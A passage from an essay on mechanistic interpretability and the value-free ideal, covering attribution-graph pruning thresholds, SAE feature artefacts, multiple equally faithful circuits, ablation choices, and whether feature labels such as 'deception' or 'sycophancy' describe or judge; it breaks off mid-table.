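*AtP* (2024) identifies two other causes of false negatives. An attention head may already attend so strongly to one word that a small change makes no difference, although a large one would. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist components and run exact experiments only on those, so they may never discover that a component was wrongly left out.

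### Influence in an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the attribution graphs used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, scores a component by all the paths that lead from it to the output. The nodes of a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and "error nodes", which stand for activity the features fail to reproduce. The connection from a source s to a target t has the weight

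A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the strength of the link on that prompt. The pruning algorithm then works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight.
2. Divide the weights coming into each node by their total, so that every row of the table A adds up to 1.
3. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Here A contains the direct connections, A² the paths with two steps, and so on, while I is the identity matrix.
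4. Average each node's influence on the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Sort the nodes and keep them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total influence.
6. Score each remaining connection by its strength times its target's influence, and cut that list in the same way.

For example, suppose an output gets 60% of its input from a feature for "Texas" and 40% from one for "Dallas", and the "Texas" feature gets half of its input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so it ranks above "Texas", whose influence is 0.6, even though "Texas" has the stronger direct connection.

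The Anthropic researchers checked the score on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than direct connections did, and both did better than activation size. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. This is good evidence that the score tracks causal effects, but the researchers held the attention patterns fixed in both the graphs and the intervention experiments, so the experiments couldn't reveal effects that work by changing what the model attends to.

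Those effects can be the most interesting part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The score also handles inhibition badly. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, for a total of 1. Removing the second source would raise the total to 5. But the first two steps give the sources shares of 56% and 44%, which don't show that they oppose each other.

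A feature that other features have suppressed doesn't appear in the graph, because by default the graph includes only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so an explanation of why the model made up an answer may depend on a feature that was inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional "Michael Batkin", a comparison that required them to suspect in advance that familiarity mattered.

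### Where Anthropic made the cut

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the connections. The researchers write that their "choice of thresholds is arbitrary" and that they set the thresholds by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret.

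They give figures for one prompt, in which a model completes an invented acronym. Completeness is a measure of how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% more than quadruples the number of nodes to read. The table has no obvious point where extra nodes stop being worthwhile.

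*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sets the cutoff either at one fixed minimum score for all connections or at a share of each layer's total. The second option protects layers whose scores are small overall. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in models that process images and text, applies a separate threshold to each kind of input. Its default settings prune only a little over half of the nodes.

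Published diagrams are often smaller than the pruned graphs. The Anthropic researchers say they show the parts they believe are most noteworthy and often leave out "boring" but necessary ones, such as features for "this is a math problem". They deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these smaller diagrams explain. Because the numerical threshold is explicit, another researcher can change it and see what happens, which isn't possible with a judgement about what is boring.

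### A feature with 15% of the influence

Suppose that a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and that four features in its graph hold all the influence on a rejection:

| Feature | Share of influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 50% | 50% |
| Debts | 28% | 78% |
| Postcode | 15% | 93% |
| Job title | 7% | 100% |

A cut at 80% keeps only income and debts, because adding the postcode would take the total to 93%. A cut at 95% also keeps the postcode. At the 80% cut, the model appears to judge applicants only by their finances. But an auditor looking for discrimination might consider the postcode the most important feature in the graph, because it can stand in for ethnicity.

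A lower score doesn't make the postcode less of a problem, because influence measures how much a feature contributes, not whether it should. The auditor could raise the threshold, but would then have to read several times as many nodes in a real graph. Searching the full graph for features that resemble protected characteristics would take less work, but the auditor would then be choosing what to look at based on their own concerns rather than the score.

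A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that the cut affects only the presentation. "Income and debts account for 78% of the influence" is true whatever anyone thinks about discrimination, and a researcher who publishes the whole ranking lets readers choose their own cut. This is a good answer for a claim that narrow. But "The model decides by income and debts" also implies that the remaining 22% is negligible, and whether it is depends on the purpose.

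Trying several thresholds helps with a different problem, the arbitrariness of any single threshold. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) took graphs for 50 short factual prompts to Gemma 2 2B and pruned each one with nine combinations of node and connection thresholds. On average, two circuits from the same graph shared only about a third of their combined connections. Parekh proposes reporting the connections that survive every setting. These are less likely to depend on an arbitrary threshold, but they also tend to be the strongest. In a test with 25 settings, connections that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. In the loan example, this rule would keep income and drop the postcode if even one setting excluded it.

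### When the top-ranked features are artefacts

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in seven of ten models, the features that mattered most to the network were harder to find again than other features. Delisle and Tan trained TopK sparse autoencoders with different seeds and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In five of the models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features typically had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

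The cause was a small number of extremely large activations, which language models use to draw attention to certain tokens, often the first in a text. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers lay along a single direction, called the first principal component. An SAE can rebuild this direction with one feature that points along it, or with dozens that point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel out. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so training doesn't favor the single feature, and each seed produces a different set of features.

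Removing one piece upsets the cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. So the ablation score measured a real effect, but much of it came from how a particular SAE had divided up the direction.

Their correction, which they call a bypass, subtracts the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A simpler correction for existing SAEs is to exclude from the ranking any feature that noticeably aligns with the dominant direction. This removed at most 4% of features and worked about as well.

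The new rankings were also more useful, though the gain was small in some models. The researchers picked five features from each top 50 and used them to try to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. With the simpler correction, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

Both corrections require a judgement about what deserves an explanation. Delisle and Tan call everything outside the dominant direction "content", even though the network relies on that direction to control its attention. Leaving it out makes sense when looking for concepts, but it discards the main evidence about why the network attends to the first token.

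### Whether single-token features are necessary

The simplest features respond to one word and its variants, so deleting one should lower that word's logit. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They deleted such features by subtracting their contribution from a layer's activations, then compared the change in the word's logit with the change after deleting other features that were about as active. They tested all or nearly all layers of seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, deleting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more.

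The experiment establishes that single-token features usually have some effect of the expected kind, but not that they are "necessary" for the model to produce the word. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the sample, and deleting one lowered its word's logit by only 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of that word by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers mattered more, with an average drop of 0.52.

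The ranking also depended on where the researchers measured the effect of deleting a feature. In two models, deleting late-layer features reduced the final logit about 3 to 30 times as much as deleting early-layer features, but the early deletions disrupted the layers that followed more. Scoring features only by their effect on the final output therefore tends to rank the early ones low.

The results also depended on the SAE. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word kept roughly the same rank after 96% to 98% of deletions, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. These collections were made for different language models, so this comparison can't separate the SAE's effect from the model's. Cho and colleagues had two kinds of SAE for Gemma 3 1B, which allows a fairer comparison. The figure was 91% with one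 kind and 68% with the other. Whether a feature is found to be necessary therefore depends on both the network and the SAE.

### What a causal score depends on

The ablation effect of a component is a matter of fact once researchers have chosen the output measure, the replacement activity and the inputs. Two people with opposite views about lending should then get the same number, but they may have reason to make those three choices differently.

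In the loan example, one researcher might measure the probability of approval, while another might measure how much that probability differs between two applicants who differ only in sex. A component that raises every applicant's probability by the same amount would score high on the first measure and zero on the second. Both scores are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the researcher wants to explain approvals or unequal treatment.

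The choice of replacement can change the result just as much. Delisle and Tan repeated their GPT-2 ranking, this time replacing each feature's activity with a random draw from its usual activity instead of zero. When they did this at every token, only 4% of the top 50 features reappeared in another run. When they did it only where the feature was already active, 83% did. This choice is more epistemic than the choice of output, since researchers can argue about which replacement best isolates a feature's role.

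The choice of inputs determines which components can score as important. Delisle and Tan measured importance on Wikipedia articles, where a feature that responds only to requests for help with weapons would score close to zero, even if the calculation were exact. For that feature to rank high, an auditor would have to include such requests in the test data, and so decide which harms to look for before scoring anything.

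## When several different circuits explain the same behaviour

Even when every component has a definite ablation effect, several circuits might pass the same tests, so the behaviour may not have a definite circuit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

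### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". Their outputs are identical but their intermediate steps differ, so it makes sense to ask which steps the network follows and which neurons carry them out.

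The researchers tried both usual strategies. In the first, which starts with a location, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, kept those that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for every consistent way to read the neurons as logic gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that track its steps. To test a match, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree.

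| Test | Explanations with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| The circuit computes XOR without the rest of the network | 85 circuits |
| The neurons of a circuit can all be read as logic gates | About 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Changes to the algorithm and to the network have the same effect | 159 ways of placing two algorithms in the network |

The first strategy therefore produced more than 45,000 explanations. For the second, the researchers tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement, and both fitted perfectly.

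These counts overstate the number of really different explanations. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But the two algorithms do have different steps, and both passed the causal test on the same network.

The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The implications for language models are unclear, because they perform far more tasks but are also far larger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten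 zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit also failed to single out one explanation. They question whether anyone should reject an entirely different account because it has one more node.

### How the ablation method defines the task

Researchers sometimes find different circuits for the same behaviour in a language model because they disagree about what the circuit has to do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explained this using the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues' averages over three-name sentences remove what varies between the sentences but keep what they share, including the fact that a name comes next. The averages therefore preserve the effect of the components that make the model output a name, even when those components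 are outside the circuit.

Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too, so a circuit tested this way has to include those components. Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task." They advise researchers to use zeros if they want the circuit to cover the decision to output a name, and averages if they only want to know how the model chooses between names.

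Miller and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position in a text, the program calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with activity from another input (resampling) therefore changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Setting its activity to zero (zero ablation) breaks the calculation, so by that test it is. Earlier work had searched for the circuit with methods based on resampling but judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit, which made the methods look unreliable. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

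Some differences between ablation methods don't correspond to any sensible difference between tasks. The IOI circuit's original faithfulness score was 87%, but Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0% by changing details such as whether they ablated whole heads or single connections. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a much higher score than averaging first and then calculating the percentage, though it would be a stretch to say that the two calculations concern different behaviours.

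In newer models, a circuit's score still depends on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling ablation to find circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

The clearest recent case is in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, two-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons help the model recall capitals.

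But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activity was about 2.53 whatever the question, typically varying by 0.12. They supply something the model needs for all these questions, and there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular country. So they belong in an explanation of how the model answers questions in this format, but not in an explanation of why it says "Paris" and not "Stockholm". In this case, a researcher can choose between setting the activity to zero and resampling it from other questions by saying which of the two they want to explain.

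### Two circuits with 4% of their connections in common

Even with a fixed ablation method, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform IOI when everything outside them is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both favoured the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit, which is close to what chance would produce. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

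Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the same task that operate side by side in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their own results give reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including more than 90% of the second circuit, the model favoured the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing. If the second circuit were a separate mechanism, we would expect it to keep working. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

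The shared connections seem to matter. Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and found 11 connections shared by all 20 circuits. These 11 alone gave the right name over 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a single path through one MLP and one attention head, gave it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers barred the search from using those three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

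The three connections look like an essential core only if we treat IOI as one task. The repeated name comes first in the opening clause of some IOI sentences and second in others. When Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit for each order separately, they found sparse circuits that worked well without any of the three connections. They take this as evidence against a core that every explanation must include. A researcher who thinks handling both orders is part of IOI could reply that the core is still essential to IOI, and that the separate circuits explain two narrower tasks.

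The number of rival circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Favouring the right name over the wrong one is an easy test, since guessing succeeds half the time. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to favour the right name with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their connections under the first requirement and 34% under the second. A stricter requirement therefore removes much of the variety, but not nearly all of it.

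Yavuz found similar alternatives among individual neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz followed this up in smaller models to find out how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz wrote questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba, and copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

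Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. It is true that "these 12 neurons" produce the effect, but a reader could easily take that to mean that all 12 are necessary.

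### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Circuits with different connections may perform the same calculation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on a simple copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers used four sets of words, each from a different frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth set that reflected how often words occur in ordinary text. They ran three searches for each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which produced 75 circuits.

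The models may not have separate circuits for rare and common words, even though the searches found different ones. Circuits for different word-frequency bands shared 76% of their connections in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, compared with 80% and 39% for two searches on the same band. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band also improved performance on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

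The researchers then swapped each model's internal activity between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the output followed the swapped-in activity at least 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models copy rare and common words in the same way.

To check that the test wouldn't always find the same mechanism, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, a network had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, the circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

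In the copying task, Makou and colleagues defined a shared core as the connections that appeared in circuits for at least three of the five sets of words. This core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million weights. A stricter core of connections found for all five sets recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The looser core isn't unique either, since different versions of it overlapped by about 66% in the largest model. It is much more stable than any single circuit, but someone still has to decide how often a connection must appear to count as shared.

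A common way of evaluating circuits can hide this. Under strict evaluation, researchers keep only the connections that the search selected. Under the common, looser method, they keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Switching to the looser method raised the stricter core's accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to 97%. A researcher who saw only the 97% figure would conclude that the stricter core explains almost everything.

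Makou and colleagues also found circuits with different connections but interchangeable behaviour in a second task, making a verb agree with its subject. Their circuits keep each connection at all text positions or none, so the experiments could miss a model that uses the same connection at different positions for rare and common words. Their results show that repeated searches are unstable and that many circuits pass the same tests. As they acknowledge, this doesn't establish that the model itself runs several independent mechanisms. Chen and colleagues make that stronger claim, although Niu worked on both papers.

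### When the worse circuit gets the better faithfulness score

If several circuits of the same size are available, an obvious rule is to choose the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Then, on a separate set of prompts, they checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. For the greater-than task, they instead checked whether the year the circuit gave was late enough. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second test.

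Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automated methods had found for IOI, greater-than and two other language tasks. With resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the circuit with the better score was less accurate by an average of only one or two percentage points.

Some misranking is expected because the two tests measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, so its probabilities nearly match the model's but its answer is wrong. Another gives 90% and 10%, so its answer is right but its probabilities are very different. Which circuit is worse depends on whether a researcher wants to reproduce the model's answers or its probabilities.

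In a separate experiment, which rules out problems with the search methods, the researchers used a program to generate rival circuits by swapping some parts of published circuits for an equal number of other parts. The table gives the share of pairs that the score misranked, with the average loss on the second test in brackets:

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
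| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zeros, the score for greater-than was wrong more often than a coin toss would be, and the mistakes were large. But Geng and colleagues always used resampling for the second test. Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit tested with zeros may have to do more than one tested with resampling, so a circuit that ranks first with zeros could be the better explanation of the broader task. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows how strongly the two methods disagree, but not which one is right. The figures for resampling don't have this problem, since both tests use resampling.

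Geng and colleagues think the cause is that the components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it. Ablation replaces those signals, which disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's original activity on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, and it also worked on new prompts. Restoring the signals going into a single component was often enough.

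This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the mistakes. But the researchers tested only misranked pairs and tried up to 50 restorations on each. Restoring signals might reverse correct rankings just as easily, so it isn't yet a better way to choose circuits.

### What settles the choice between equivalent circuits

Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. New kinds of tests can shrink the class. Until they do, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which explanations remain possible. An ablation experiment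 supports the claim that a circuit affects the behaviour on the tested prompts, but not the claim that it is the only circuit that does.

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory if it also fits rival theories, and some of them use this to argue against value-freedom. For circuits, the argument needs a further step, because if 75 circuits fit the evidence, a researcher's moral or practical aims could determine which one they publish, but so could many other things.

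The choice between circuits is often an accident. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced a method that removes connections one at a time. Chen and colleagues found that the resulting IOI circuit changes with the order in which the method visits the attention heads in a layer. The circuits had about 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every run. The usual order follows the heads' index numbers, which have no meaning. It would be odd to say that keeping this conventional default expresses a moral or political preference.

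Researchers can also appeal to epistemic values. They might choose the smallest circuit, or follow Makou and colleagues' recommendation to run at least three searches and keep the connections that most of them find. Someone who wants a reproducible finding has a good reason to prefer the stable connections, whatever else they care about. These criteria can conflict or end in a tie, as simplicity did in the toy networks, but the researcher could then pick at random or publish both circuits without appealing to a moral aim.

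Sometimes researchers don't need to choose between circuits, because their claim holds for all of them. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, the heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it were concentrated in the connections shared by all five sets of words. A researcher can report that the model copies in this way without deciding which circuit is the real one.

However, a shared core can be too general to explain much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task, but that circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs. Before presenting a core as the explanation of copying, a researcher should check whether it also appears in circuits for unrelated tasks.

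The choice matters more when the circuits in a class have different practical implications. Suppose two equally faithful circuits explain why a bank's model rejected a loan, but only one includes the applicant's postcode. If the bank publishes the other one to avoid an investigation, it is choosing based on its interests, because the evidence supports both circuits equally. It could instead disclose that some of the circuits that passed its tests use the postcode.

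But researchers can rarely disclose the whole class. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours to find 75 circuits for one copying task, in models with at most 1.4 billion weights. In larger models, researchers will usually find only a few of the circuits that would pass their tests, and they may miss one that uses the postcode.

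## Whether the names given to features describe or judge

Identifying a postcode feature in a circuit involves naming it, and readers depend on such names to understand a circuit diagram. Some names, such as "closing bracket", only describe, while others, such as "deception", also seem to pass judgement.

### How a feature gets its name

A person or a language model looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Steven Bills and colleagues first proposed this method for neurons in 2023, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025).

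Naming features with a language model is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to describe each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most, then tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that didn't. Naming and testing 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 went on the tests.

There are three common tests:

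- **Detection:** The model reads a passage and judges whether any token in it activates the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** The model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.
- **Simulation:** The model predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation with its real activity.

All three measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. A description can score well and still miss what the feature does inside the network. Experiments on random networks showed that it can also score well when the feature reflects nothing the network has learned.

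A score can be hard to interpret even as a measure of prediction. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. According to Chen's reconstruction, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that counted the marks without using the description. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, the rule was right 96.9% of the time (averaging its accuracy on active and inactive passages), compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

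Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But 84% is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can do better. Swapping descriptions between features is a more informative check. On passages without these clues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with a feature's activity when the model read the right description, and 0.01 when it read another feature's.

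There are also no known correct descriptions to check a feature's description against. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that language models both write and score the descriptions, and that different models often contradict each other about the same feature. Their tool shows people descriptions from three models alongside three kinds of scores, on the assumption that a description is more reliable if several models agree on it. People can then record what went wrong, for example that the descriptions missed a shared topic or tone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree because they share biases. If all three models use "deception" for any false statement, comparing their descriptions won't reveal the mistake.

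### Features that miss part of what their label describes

A good score doesn't show that a feature responds to everything its label describes. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only half of all harmful requests. The usual test compares passages that activate the feature with random passages that don't. Few random passages contain harmful requests, so the test will rarely include any that the feature misses, and the label will pass. Delisle and Tan used a harder test, with passages that activate a similar feature but not the one they were testing.

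Tian and colleagues measured the problem directly in September 2025. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Because the method doesn't use the feature's label, a bad label can't cause a low score.

Of 10,000 features sampled from a sparse autoencoder with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 met the requirements for the test, and 1,347 of those had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of the 1,347 were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth.

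Tian and colleagues tested whether the generated passages were just poor imitations by having people compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. People found 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The samples were small (62 and 24 passages), but the results suggest that most of the failures were due to the features rather than poor imitation.

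Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, so that a feature for mathematics does not activate when a feature for algebra does.

These figures may be too favourable for the features that matter most to an auditor. Tian and colleagues left out features too rare to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the passages were shorter. A deception feature could easily fall into either group, since a reader often needs a lot of context to recognize deception.

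Missed cases are also harder to identify for a deception feature than for a closing-bracket feature. Anyone can list the closing brackets in a text and count how many the feature failed to respond to, but people have to agree on which passages are deceptive before they can do the same for deception.

### Thick concepts

Philosophers call concepts such as deception "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams introduced the term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), giving "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude" as examples. The facts determine whether someone lied, but calling something a lie also usually gives someone a reason to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts these concepts with thin ones, such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much, and with purely descriptive ones, such as "red". A feature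 name such as "closing bracket" is also purely descriptive.

Other common labels are thick too. Calling a response "sycophancy" requires a standard for how much agreement or praise the user deserves, because a model that agrees with a user who is right isn't being sycophantic. Calling a passage "toxic" requires a judgment about which uses of insults and threats are acceptable, because a news report may quote a threat in order to condemn it. People who disagree about which uses are acceptable will also disagree about which passages are toxic.

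### Whether the description can stand alone

Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), distinguished characterizing judgements, about how far something has a given characteristic, from appraising judgements, which express approval or disapproval. He thought that people could always separate the two in principle. A biologist who concludes that an animal is anaemic makes a characterizing judgement, even though the normal number of red blood cells is somewhat vague. Calling anaemia undesirable is an appraising judgement. The biologist can diagnose anaemia without disapproving of it, but has to judge that an animal is anaemic before disapproving of its anaemia.

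Nagel accepted that people who call someone "deceitful" or "cruel" normally express disapproval. But physicists also express disapproval when they call a pump inefficient, and he saw no reason why people couldn't separate the disapproval from the description. He thought the difficulties were practical, since the language is vague and the reworded sentences would often be unwieldy. On this view, "the deception feature is active" could mean only that a text has certain characteristics, and readers could decide whether that is bad.

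In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2004) replies that no one can say what the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" is. R. M. Hare had suggested that "cruel" describes an action as causing deep suffering and adds that it is wrong. But before anaesthesia, every operation caused great pain, and surgeons were not normally cruel. And someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam concludes that people can tell which cases are cruel only if they can at least imagine the point of view from which cruelty matters.

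Bernard Williams argues that the way people extend a thick concept to new cases depends on the interest behind it. An outsider can learn to predict how they will use the word without sharing their values, but has to use imagination to understand why they care.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument works against views on which the description alone determines where a thick concept applies. Someone who thinks that "morally good" picks out a real property can still divide a thick concept into a description and an evaluation, and say that both determine where it applies. But anyone who wants to replace "deception" with a neutral label needs the description to be enough by itself, so the argument applies to them.

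Unlike whether an act is cruel, whether a feature is active on a passage doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the passage. Which passages activate the feature is therefore a value-free fact, and evaluation enters only when someone labels those passages deceptive. The network may have learned to group texts much as people do, because people who use the word "deception" wrote its training data. A language model that uses the label to predict the feature's activity also learned from such texts, so its success doesn't show that deception has a neutral definition.

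### Restating a "deception" feature

Suppose researchers find a feature that makes a model more likely to deny things it has done. They could call it "deception" or say that it "raises the probability of statements contradicting information present elsewhere in the model". With the longer label, they wouldn't be mentioning a motive or condemning anything.

It also covers different cases. Iwan Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. They point out that a person can deceive without saying anything false, and can say false things without deceiving, as in fiction or by mistake. The table compares the two labels on some invented cases:

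| Case | Fits the neutral label? | Deception by the standard definition? |
|---|---|---|
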